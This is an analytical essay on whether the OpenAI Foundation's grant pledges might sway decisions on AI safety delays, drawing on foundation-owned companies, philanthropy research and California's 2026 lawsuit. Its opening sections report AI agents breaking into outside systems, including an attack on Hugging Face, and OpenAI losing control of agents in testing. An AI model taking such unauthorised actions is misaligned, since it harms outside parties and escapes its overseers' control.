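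Altman's preference for a joint pause can also be interpreted in more than one way. If rivals stop too, OpenAI loses few customers to them, which protects the share price. But a lone pause may do little for safety if less careful companies carry on, so someone who cared only about the danger might also prefer a joint one. OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, backed combining action by the leading laboratories with government measures to change their incentives, and said detailed proposals on pace would follow. OpenAI had also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes in reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

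Critics think OpenAI acts only once it has been caught. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called its culture "broken". The company answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Its previous head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the July attack. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, the last just before the attack.

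California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He made the same charge in a newsletter and added that the company had disregarded red flags, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

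*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point about the industry, because Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems, but that doesn't answer the complaint about what OpenAI knew in June.

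Both accounts can be largely true. OpenAI accepted some disadvantage by delaying real work in August and September, but it also resumed tests in July that it should have stopped. Its record suggests that it slows down once a danger is obvious, particularly when officials are watching, and is much less reliable before then. Competition and overconfidence are enough to explain that pattern. Robinson's and Bonta's criticisms concern the company's culture and its pursuit of growth, and the public case against OpenAI does not depend on the Foundation's promises to patients.

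### What California is suing over

Bonta's complaint rests on two general laws, though he could have accused OpenAI of breaking the conditions he negotiated in 2025. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's introduction sets out the case without mentioning the conditions or the mission-only rule. Evidence about them could still enter the case, and the state could bring a separate claim for breach.

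Others had pressed him to use the agreement. In May 2026, the Eyes on OpenAI coalition asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the 2025 commitments protected enough against conflicts of interest. The Economic Security Project, which published the request, quoted one member saying that evidence from the Musk trial obliged him to revisit the deal. By September, Not For Private Gain was calling OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face attack.

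The unfair competition claim he chose is probably easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only rule, which would require California to establish what directors considered when they made a decision. For unfair competition, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what its staff did. Winning would force OpenAI to improve its testing but would not settle whether anyone had put money before the mission.

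The suit also names the Foundation as a defendant. California seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution and any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged practices. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, each defendant's penalty would be only $200,000. But courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, and a million people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. A director worried about money for patients now has to consider that too little caution could also reduce that money, both through a direct claim against the Foundation and through a fall in the value of its shares.

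### What the private record might contain

Board discussions are private, and the mission-only rule gives directors good reason to leave grants out of any public explanation of a safety decision. OpenAI's silence about grants is therefore weak evidence for or against their influence on those decisions.

The Musk trial made some of OpenAI's files public, and critics used them to publicise Altman's and D'Angelo's interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. If the files had shown a director opposing a delay because it would hurt the grants, somebody would probably have publicised that too. But Musk's case was about OpenAI's founding promises and its restructuring. The trial also took place about six months after the $25 billion pledge, so few of the documents are likely to have dealt with safety decisions made while the pledge existed.

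California's suit is better placed to find such evidence. It concerns the summer of 2026, when the Foundation was reportedly approving grants while the company was testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, and the state can seek board papers from the Foundation as a party to the case. Bonta says he has had little cooperation so far, and that his subpoenas have produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The most relevant documents would be internal: the safety committee's requests to the company, the replies, and any message in which a director or executive mentioned the grants while discussing whether to stop.

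## Charities that depend on one company's shares

OpenAI's pledge dates only from October 2025, and its board papers are private. Other charities have depended on one company's shares for decades, and some have had to choose publicly between that company's value and something else. Their records help test two steps of the argument, that a fall in the share price cuts grants and that charity directors change business decisions because of it. Each of the three charities below had enough votes to decide its company's future.

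| Charity | Share of the company | Share of the votes | Money for its cause each year | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | 28.1% | 77.1% | DKK 11.8 billion (€1.6 billion) | A falling share price and a company board it thought too slow |
| Milton Hershey School Trust, 2002 | About 32% | 77% | $119 million of investment income for one school | Whether to sell the company |
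| Wellcome Trust, 1992 | About 74% | About 74% | Roughly £100 million | How much of the company to sell |

### Record giving in a bad year

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company that makes insulin and the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. Its articles require it to keep control, according to the foundation's *Ownership*, and it does so through unlisted shares with ten times the votes of ordinary shares.

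Novo Nordisk's share price began to fall in mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground in the obesity market. By October 2025 it was down 45% for the year, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Novo Nordisk Stock Reacts to Recent Board Changes* (2025). Novo Holdings (2026), which manages the charity's wealth, reported that its total assets shrank from DKK 1,060 billion to DKK 694 billion during 2025, mainly because of Novo Nordisk.

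The Novo Nordisk Foundation increased its giving even though it lost about a third of its wealth. Its *Annual Report 2025* reports DKK 11.8 billion in grants and philanthropic investments, more than the previous year's record, and forecasts about DKK 11.9 billion of new grants in 2026. The foundation also kept to its promise of DKK 10 billion over ten years for nature and forests in Denmark, and added as much as DKK 5.5 billion for an institute that supports start-ups.

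It could do this because its grants depend on cash, which held up better than the share price. Novo Nordisk's net profit was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, and dividends from the two companies the charity controls rose from DKK 13.0 billion to DKK 15.4 billion. The charity also had DKK 238 billion in other investments, which have produced about half of Novo Holdings' results over ten years.

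Novo Holdings still lost a source of gains when Novo Nordisk suspended its share buyback. It gained DKK 10.1 billion from the buyback in 2024 and nothing in 2025. Novo Nordisk also expects its sales and operating profit to fall by 4% to 12% in 2026, so its dividends may shrink. But a charity with other investments has time to adjust.

The OpenAI Foundation has much less of this protection, because OpenAI pays no dividend and the Foundation owns little else. Its main protection is that it gives away less than 1% of its stake each year. The Novo case suggests that even a steep fall in the share price need not interrupt grants at that pace, if the Foundation has already sold enough shares.

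### Why the Novo foundation replaced the company's board

When Novo Nordisk's share price fell, the Novo foundation pressed the company to move faster. In May 2025 it raised the need for a quicker change of chief executive, and the company's board agreed. According to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the foundation's chair, Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, pointed to "recent market challenges and the decline in the company's share price". He joined the company's board as an observer. In September the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, announced 9,000 job cuts, and BNN Bloomberg (2025) said the cuts had helped to lift the shares.

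In October the two boards disagreed about how many directors to replace. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), its board wanted to add a few selected skills while keeping continuity, and the charity wanted a much larger change. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors decided not to stand again. On 14 November the charity used its votes to make its own chair, Sørensen, chair of the company as well. Some investors protested, and BNN Bloomberg (2025) described his double role as a test of the foundation-ownership model.

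The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said on the day of the announcement that the company needed new skills on its board, and that acting before the annual meeting in March was best for the company and its shareholders. Sørensen told investors on a call that the old board was "perhaps too slow" to recognise changes in the American market, according to BioSpace. In the annual report, the charity again cites market challenges and the need for growth. It did not give lost grants as a reason for changing the board.

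He had an obvious reason not to mention grants, since other investors own about 72% of Novo Nordisk's capital and would object to a chair who said he was running it to fund a charity. In Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, he promised to serve all the shareholders. But the charity's annual report says that Novo Holdings expects to sell shares into future buybacks with the aim of "facilitating further grant-awarding activities". Since the charity was willing to connect buybacks with grants, its failure to do the same for the board overhaul is mild evidence that grants weren't the main concern. Its record giving that year also suggests this.

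So a charitable owner did demand speed after a rival had pulled ahead, which supports the idea that owning the shares creates pressure. This does not show that the charity's promises to grantees added to that pressure. An ordinary owner might well have replaced the chief executive after such a fall, and the speed the charity demanded concerned management and costs. The public statements give no sign that anyone wanted to shorten a drug trial.

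Sørensen chairs both the charity and the company, which also breaks the charity's own governance principle that the company's chair should be independent of it. The annual report acknowledges this and limits the arrangement to two or three years. The attorney-general conditions set no time limit on Bret Taylor holding both chairs at OpenAI. Madsen (2025), in *Forsker*, reports that Martin Jes Iversen of Copenhagen Business School said the charity had damaged the Danish foundation model. The overhaul has not settled investors' doubts either. The shares fell 7.7% on 21 September 2026, the day the company presented an updated strategy, according to Garde-Strandberg (2026), in *Novo-aktien lukker med stort fald*.

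### Hershey's cautious managers

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his shares to a trust that runs a boarding school for poor children. When this became public in the 1920s, the company's managers grew careful to keep dividends flowing to the school, according to Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2007). They write that Hershey's successor worried that swings in the price of cocoa would hurt the children. After the Second World War, when Americans wanted far more chocolate than the company made, he rationed its products instead of expanding, and ordered sixteen silos to store 64 million pounds of cocoa beans.

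Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of concern for a charity's beneficiaries changing a business decision, which is the last step of the argument about OpenAI. The evidence is thin. It comes from a popular history of the chocolate industry, and a nervous manager might have hoarded cocoa even if no children had depended on the company. But if the account is right, the concern slowed the company down.

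Dependence on one company's shares might not have the same effect at OpenAI. The Hershey school lived on dividends, which a failed expansion could have interrupted. The OpenAI Foundation's grants depend instead on the share price, which a delay could lower. A director who worried about Alzheimer's laboratories as much as Hershey's successor worried about the children might therefore prefer to release a model, though the same director might also fear an accident.

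### The sale that Pennsylvania stopped

By 2002 the trustees of the Hershey trust thought that the school depended too heavily on one company. On 25 July the Wall Street Journal reported that they planned to sell their controlling stake, and the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion (Fortune, 2016), and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes jointly bid about $10.2 billion (Convenience Store News, *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*).

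Residents protested with signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town", and the school's own alumni association called the plan despicable. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, was running for governor. His office had reportedly told the trustees the previous December that they should diversify, but he now asked a court to stop the sale. He argued that it could devastate a town where about 6,200 people worked for the company, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. The trustees said that selling was consistent with their duty to protect the trust. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and on 17 September the trustees abandoned it and the shares fell to $65.

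Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which compares a share's price change on the day of some news with the change predicted from the wider market. They found that the shares rose over 25% more than expected when the plan became public, and fell nearly 12% more than expected when the trustees dropped it. They estimated that blocking the sale lost shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion and the trust about $850 million (about 15% of the trust's value).

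The first of these findings suggests that the trust had not been pushing the company to earn as much as it could. Klick and Sitkoff reason that effective trustees would already have used their votes to raise the share price, so news of a sale would have added little. However, shares in most takeover targets jump, whoever owns them, because buyers pay extra for control. Klick and Sitkoff accept that some of the rise may have come from savings a buyer expected to make, or from a buyer paying too much. The study also covers only one company, though they ran additional statistical checks for that reason.

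The lost $850 million also might not have helped any children. The school had about 1,300 pupils in 2002 and, according to a biography of Hershey that Klick and Sitkoff cite, taught no more children in 2005 than in 1963, despite its growing wealth. Their figure measures money the trust could have had, but the harm to the school depends on whether the trustees would have spent it, much as the harm from a fall in OpenAI's shares depends on when the Foundation plans to make its last grants.

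In this case the trustees openly justified a corporate decision by the beneficiaries' financial interest, and they lost. The people who depended on the company were organised and angry, while hardly anybody campaigned for the school to have more money. Groups expecting grants may have just as little influence at OpenAI, where employees and investors, not grantees, overcame the board in 2023.

Fisher's success shows that an attorney general can make a charity accept a lower share value for the sake of something else, but it is a less encouraging model for safety. He was protecting local jobs during an election campaign, and an official with similar motives might object to a safety delay that threatened jobs in California. He also had several weeks to act, because selling a large company takes months. When the judge lifted the injunction, he ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt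 written notice of any future plan to sell. The attorney-general conditions at OpenAI do not require similar notice before a model release.

The trust stopped further deals in 2007 and 2010, and by 2016 the chocolate company still made up more than two-thirds of its investments. Sitkoff told Reuters that money meant for needy children faced "needless risk" (Fortune, 2016).

### How the Wellcome Trust sold its company

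Henry Wellcome, a drug manufacturer who died in 1936, left his company to trustees who were to spend the income on medical research. The trustees owned all of it until 1986, when they sold about a quarter as the company joined the London stock market. In 1992 they sold another £2.3 billion of shares, which cut their holding to about 40%. They said this sale was meant to make the charity less dependent on one company.

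The trustees' last large decision came in 1995, when the rival drug company Glaxo offered about £9 billion for the whole of Wellcome. Glaxo approached the trustees first, and they agreed to accept unless somebody offered more. Wellcome's board opposed the bid and looked for another buyer, but none appeared. The merged company cut thousands of jobs and closed Wellcome's main British research site. The trustees had put the charity's finances ahead of the managers' wishes, which is broadly what English charity law expects of them.

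The sales themselves didn't make the charity much richer, but they increased its giving. Wellcome's dividends were small compared with its share price, so the trustees could raise their income by moving the same wealth into a mixture of investments. Yearly spending rose from roughly £100 million before the 1992 sale to more than £200 million within a few years. In 2022 the Wellcome Trust promised to spend £16 billion over ten years, a pledge similar in size to the OpenAI Foundation's. It has a diversified portfolio of well over £30 billion to pay for this, so a bad year at any one company would hardly affect the promise.

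The trustees would have received more for the shares they sold in 1992 if they had waited, because less than three years later Glaxo paid about £10 a share. But the sale reduced the charity's losses when Wellcome's shares fell in April 1993, after a large trial found that AZT, the company's best-known HIV drug, did not help infected people who had no symptoms yet. By then the charity owned 40% of the company, down from 74% before the sale.

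The AZT trial is the closest of these episodes to a disappointing safety test at OpenAI. If the trustees had been able to suppress or delay its results, they would have had about half as much to gain from doing so as a year earlier. The OpenAI Foundation could also reduce its exposure by selling shares, and it would still appoint the company's directors. The Wellcome trustees had no such right, and they gave up their say over the company when they sold all their shares.

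Concern for beneficiaries therefore appears openly as a reason to sell shares in both the Hershey and Wellcome cases. It is much harder to find as a stated reason for decisions about how to develop or sell products, which are the kind a safety delay involves. The postwar cocoa story is the only example, and there concern for beneficiaries was a reason for caution.

### What studies of foundation-owned companies found

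Three cases are too few to show how charitable owners usually behave, but Denmark has enough such owners for statistical research. Foundations there control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk as well as Novo Nordisk, and foundation-controlled companies account for more than half the value of the Danish stock market. Many economists expected these companies to perform badly, because a foundation's board members don't grow richer by supervising managers well.

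Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), he and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations did at least as well as the others. Thomsen had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of Denmark's 300 largest companies.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) used Danish company records to study time horizons. Foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour based on their earnings. The low borrowing is the most relevant to risk, since a company with little debt can survive a bad year. The research does not show that foundation-owned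 companies grow faster than others.

The Danish evidence counts against a general claim that charitable owners push for speed. If the need to fund grants made owners impatient, we would expect their companies to carry more debt, replace managers more often and pursue growth more eagerly. The evidence leans the other way on debt and manager turnover. The Novo overhaul is an exception, and it came after an unusually steep fall in the shares.

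The pattern may not hold at OpenAI, however. Founders probably leave steady, profitable companies to foundations more often than risky ones, so some of the caution may predate the foundation. Stable ownership is also partly a legal requirement. The Novo foundation, for example, cannot sell its control. Many Danish companies are also held back by a rule that their foundation must keep a majority of the votes, which limits how many new shares they can issue, so they tend to pay for growth out of profits. OpenAI can keep selling new shares to investors without the Foundation losing its right to appoint directors.

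In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies tended to perform better financially when their foundation's board was more separate from their management. They think this distance lets a foundation's directors judge the company as an outside owner would. The finding is relevant to OpenAI because its two boards overlap.

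By that measure, the OpenAI Foundation is badly placed to judge its company, though Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, not safety. More separation might make the Foundation more critical of the company's managers without making it more cautious, since an outside owner can also complain, as Sørensen did, that managers are too slow. Separate directors help safety only if they also have a different duty, which at OpenAI comes from the mission-only rule.

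### Where the comparison stops

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board helps decide whether the company's products are safe enough for the public. Hershey's and Wellcome's trustees did not have to make that decision, and the Novo foundation does not have to either. Public regulators decide whether a medicine may go on sale. If a regulator refuses to approve a new obesity drug, the Novo foundation loses money, but its directors have not chosen the loss and no grantee can blame them for it. Members of the OpenAI committee can impose a loss on the organisation whose grants they also oversee, and none of the cases or studies includes a vote of that kind.

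The Novo foundation's roots go back a century, and it already had a long record of dividends when it made its recent promises. The OpenAI Foundation is younger and has not yet been through a long fall in its company's value. Its directors may become attached to their grantees only after renewing the same laboratories' funding for several years, so their behaviour in 2026 is a poor guide to how they will behave in 2035.

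The comparison is more useful for predicting what directors will say. If OpenAI's directors behave like those at Hershey and Wellcome, they will talk about patients when they decide how many shares to sell. If they want the company to move faster, they will probably talk as Sørensen did, about competitors, growth and a board that reacted too slowly. They would be most likely to do this if a rival visibly overtook OpenAI during a safety delay, and a director who was privately thinking about grants would not need to mention them.

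## Studies of gifts, recipients and public promises

When the Hershey trustees tried to sell the chocolate company in 2002, alumni of the school their trust funds opposed the sale, although it would have made the school richer. In other cases, people who depended on a company's money have defended the company. OpenAI's grantees might likewise ask officials or the board to treat the company leniently. The directors might also feel bound by a public promise when they decide whether to release a model. Researchers have studied how people respond to gifts and promises, but never in a charity that can halt its own company's products.

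### Where companies send their gifts

Large American companies seem to use some of their charity to win influence. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied gifts by 324 corporate foundations between 1998 and 2014. They found that foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee handling an issue their company lobbied on, such as banking. When a representative left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar nonprofit without one.

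The researchers estimated how much corporate giving was political by comparing it with donations from political action committees (PACs), which companies use to fund election campaigns. They assumed that all PAC money is political. When the number of relevant issues a representative's committees covered rose by 1%, PAC donations rose by 0.637% and charitable gifts by 0.040%. Because the second figure is 6.3% of the first, they concluded that about 6.3% of corporate giving was political. That share of the roughly $18 billion companies gave in 2014 is $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what corporate PACs gave to candidates.

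The estimate rests on strong assumptions, including that a committee seat makes campaign donations and charitable gifts equally more useful to the company. If the seat increased the usefulness of campaign donations twice as much as that of charitable gifts, the political share of giving would double to 12.6%. The $1.13 billion also includes direct company gifts, which nobody can trace.

*The Political Implications of Corporate Philanthropy* (2023), a smaller study of the Senate, found little evidence of extra gifts to nonprofits connected with the senators whose votes mattered most. But its measure of a senator's importance did not always predict PAC donations either, so the measure may be at fault.

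Researchers could run the first test on the OpenAI Foundation, which publishes lists of its community grants. Its 2026 fund alone covers groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C. But even a clear result would be evidence about OpenAI's influence over government. It would help explain why officials did or did not order a delay, but would be of little use in determining whether directors chose one.

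### What recipients tell regulators

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) collected the comments that organisations submitted from 2003 to 2016 and matched 892 large companies with about 11,000 nonprofits that had received corporate grants.

In an average year, the chance that any given company and any given nonprofit commented on the same rule was 0.175%. If the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, the chance was 76% higher than the pair's usual rate. Stricter controls reduced the increase to 46%. Gifts made after the comments did not have this association, so companies were probably not rewarding groups for earlier support.

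The content of the comments changed less. After a gift, a nonprofit's comment was about 6% of a standard deviation more similar to the donor's, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. Regulators may still have noticed the grantees' comments. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was 16% of a standard deviation more similar to the company's comment. Lobbying spending did not explain this.

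These results could mean that nonprofits change their views to please a donor, or that companies fund groups that already agree with them, which can then afford to take part. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, and pointed out that such funding can still mislead an agency that mistakes a funded group for an independent one.

Some individual cases look more like the first. Save the Children dropped its campaign for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. In St. Louis, a local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, criticised coal in comments to the environmental regulator, and Peabody Coal stopped funding it. When the branch asked why, the company reportedly replied, "We only give money to our friends".

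OpenAI does not take public comment before delaying a model for safety reasons. Its Safety and Security Committee meets in private, and a grantee would normally hear about a hold only after the committee had made its decision. Friendly grantees would be more useful to OpenAI when a legislature or regulator was considering a restriction, because they could testify that it would hurt their work.

### Two tobacco cases

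In 1994, New York's city council was considering tighter limits on smoking. The cigarette maker Philip Morris, based in the city, gave generously to museums and theatres. Its executives telephoned arts groups they had funded and asked them to put in a good word with the council's speaker, Peter Vallone. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society reproduces part of Paul Goldberger's New York Times article about the calls. An official of one group told Goldberger that "the message was clear": the arts needed Philip Morris money to stay in New York.

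According to Tobacco Tactics' *CSR*, an entry by University of Bath researchers on arts sponsorship, the council relaxed parts of the bill after pressure from cultural groups and lobbying by the industry. Nobody can separate the effect of the cultural groups from that of the industry. The city still adopted the law, which took effect in 1995.

The calls were part of a wider practice. In *Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy*, Fooks and Gilmore (2013) used confidential British American Tobacco documents and earlier research on the industry to identify six political uses of tobacco companies' giving, including building support for the companies' positions, weakening opponents and getting access to policymakers.

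The arts groups' argument has the same form as the argument about delay at OpenAI. But the groups made it only after the company called them, and nothing suggests that OpenAI has made similar calls.

In 2003 public officials made a similar argument, with much more money at stake. An Illinois judge had ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the risks of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if it lost. Philip Morris warned that the bond could bankrupt it and that it might miss a payment of about $2.5 billion due to the states on 15 April under their 1998 settlement over the cost of smoking.

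A week before the deadline, 37 attorneys general asked the judge to lower the bond. In a statement published by the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, they said they were protecting "the interests of innocent third parties", not Philip Morris. Those third parties included young people who benefited from programmes the payments supported. The judge cut the bond to a $6 billion note and several hundred million dollars in deposits, and the company said it would pay the states on time. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris* reported that the state supreme court left the lower bond in place in September. In 2005 the same court threw out the $10.1 billion judgment.

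The officials' appeal to young people was partly convenient. In *Real Issue in Illinois Case is Philip Morris' Continuing Deception*, Myers (2003) noted that the brief repeatedly mentioned tobacco prevention, on which the states were spending about 4% of that year's settlement money. Myers ran the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which wanted the states to spend more on prevention. The brief's supporters could answer that more than half of the money went to public health programmes of some kind. Still, this is the best example of people citing a sympathetic beneficiary to protect income they wanted for many reasons. A director who mentioned cures to avoid a delay would be doing the same.

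The amount a state stood to lose did not determine whether it signed the brief. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, but California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* lists it among the states that did not sign, along with Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas. The states that signed also told Philip Morris that they would sue it if it missed the payment.

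The states had a legal right to a fixed sum on a fixed date, and they believed the company when it said it might default. Very few people waiting for the OpenAI Foundation's money are in that position. Lowering the bond also put no smoker at additional risk, whereas lifting a hold on a dangerous model could harm people immediately. The Foundation's grantees would face a choice like the states' if large instalments were due soon and a court or regulator stopped OpenAI from selling its models.

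### OpenAI's recipients and critics

Critics of OpenAI had organised before it had given away much money. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition formed while the company was exploring an end to nonprofit control. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, who runs the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

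Aguilar has also argued that the giving is a distraction. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a commission of prominent Californians to advise on its philanthropy. He called it a publicity stunt to draw attention away from the transfer of charitable assets into private hands. A former OpenAI employee suspected that the company was courting nonprofits that might otherwise oppose its restructuring. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

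In late 2025, OpenAI introduced a $2 million grant programme for research on AI's harms, which some critics called "grantwashing". They worried that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent work, while the largest risks went unaddressed. If they are right, the grants help OpenAI avoid restraint by making outsiders less likely to demand it, whether or not the directors would regret losing grants.

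During Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition. It sought their internal messages about organising and funding, and looked for links to Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigned for California's AI safety law, wrote in October 2025 that his subpoena also asked for private messages about that law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had reasonable questions about who was funding groups that had backed Musk's case. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

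A small charity that has seen both the grants and the subpoenas might well hesitate before calling for OpenAI to slow down. One good counterexample is PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and received $450,000 from the first community fund. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant placed no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all such charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation lets recipients of its second fund use any AI tool or none.

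News organisations have a more awkward relationship with OpenAI because they report on it. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He counts $25 million in cash to newsrooms over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google has given. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and two of the organisations that distribute OpenAI's money are occasional clients of his. He does not think newsrooms should turn donors away for their business practices and has no complaint about how they are using the money, but he advises caution.

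OpenAI sometimes gives money in fields where people are already angry with it. In October 2026 it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation after a backlash among mathematicians, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The timing suggests that the company hoped to repair relations, as many donors do, but it is little evidence of whether the recipients will become less critical.

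No recipient of OpenAI's money appears to have publicly opposed a safety delay, a regulation or any other restraint on the company. This is some evidence that grantees are not already lobbying for it, but they have had little opportunity. Most are small community groups with no reason to take a position on model releases. The research institutions, which expect further rounds of funding, have been grantees for less than a year. A group that favoured a restraint but kept quiet to protect its grant would also look the same in the public record as one with no opinion.

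Critics of the pledges mostly want the money sooner. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant-maker, called the first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources. Days after the March announcement of at least $1 billion, the essay *$1 billion is not enough* argued that, given its own expectations about AI, the Foundation should give far more, far faster.

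The demand made by Howard and in the essay could have the unrequested side effect of speeding up OpenAI's model releases, because a foundation that has to sell more stock each year cares more about this year's price.

### What a promise does to the person who made it

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had pairs of strangers play a game for money in which the second player could act generously or keep more for themselves. When second players could send a message beforehand, many promised to be generous, and the share who acted generously rose from 44% to 67%. Each version of the game had just over forty pairs.

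In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg gave some players new partners after the players had exchanged messages. The new partners had received promises from somebody else and expected just as much as the original partners. Players who were switched acted as promised considerably less often than players who had given their own word. People apparently dislike breaking a promise more than they dislike disappointing someone.

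On that evidence, David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano probably feel less bound by the $25 billion pledge than the directors who were on the board when it was made. Those directors may feel strongly committed to it, but they could vote for a short delay without breaking it.

Research on escalating commitment describes another way a past decision can trap people. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive choosing which of a company's two divisions would get research money. Some made the choice themselves, and others read that a predecessor had made it. They then learned how the division had done and decided how much of another $20 million it should get.

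| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| A predecessor | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw thought they were trying to justify their first decision. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, combined the results of later research and found support for most of the proposed causes of this behavior, including personal responsibility.

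J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek looked for the effect in decisions about advertising and product design. They found little evidence of it in seven comparisons with 365 participants (*Escalation Bias*, 1993).

Studies of people at work are more relevant to a board. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that they wrote off bad loans more readily after their senior managers changed. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* (2011), by John Beshears and Katherine Milkman, examined forecasts of company earnings. Analysts who made an unusual forecast that proved wrong adjusted their later forecasts less than their colleagues did, which made those forecasts less accurate. Analysts put their names to their forecasts, so the forecasts are a fairly close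 parallel to a public pledge.

It is harder to say which commitments OpenAI's directors would escalate. Taken literally, these studies predict that directors would keep paying for a disappointing Alzheimer's project because they had approved it, and that they might want to finish an expensive training run they had approved, even after a worrying safety test. That second danger is real, but it comes from the decision to build the model and would exist at a company with no charity. Replacing some of the people who made the original decision seems to help, as it did at the banks, so Christiano's arrival may be useful for reasons unrelated to his expertise.

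Staw's students also spent imaginary money and answered to nobody. Safety committee members decide together, can ask for more information, and have a legal duty to consider only the mission. Some of those conditions probably reduce the pressure to justify an earlier choice, although group members can also persuade each other to defend one.

### Whether giving excuses carelessness

Directors might also feel that a generous foundation has earned the company some latitude. Psychologists call the tendency to behave worse after doing something good moral licensing. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), by the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni, tested for it in a workplace. They hired more than 3,000 people for a short online job without telling them it was an experiment. They told some of the workers that the employer also gave to charity. About 20% more workers cheated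 by shirking their main task when the employer gave.

The experiment was large and realistic, but it involved temporary workers who cheated their employer. The closest equivalent at OpenAI would be an engineer who skipped a tedious test because the company does so much good elsewhere. Nothing in the accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that anyone thought this way. The workers also had no say in the giving, whereas OpenAI's directors made the pledge themselves.

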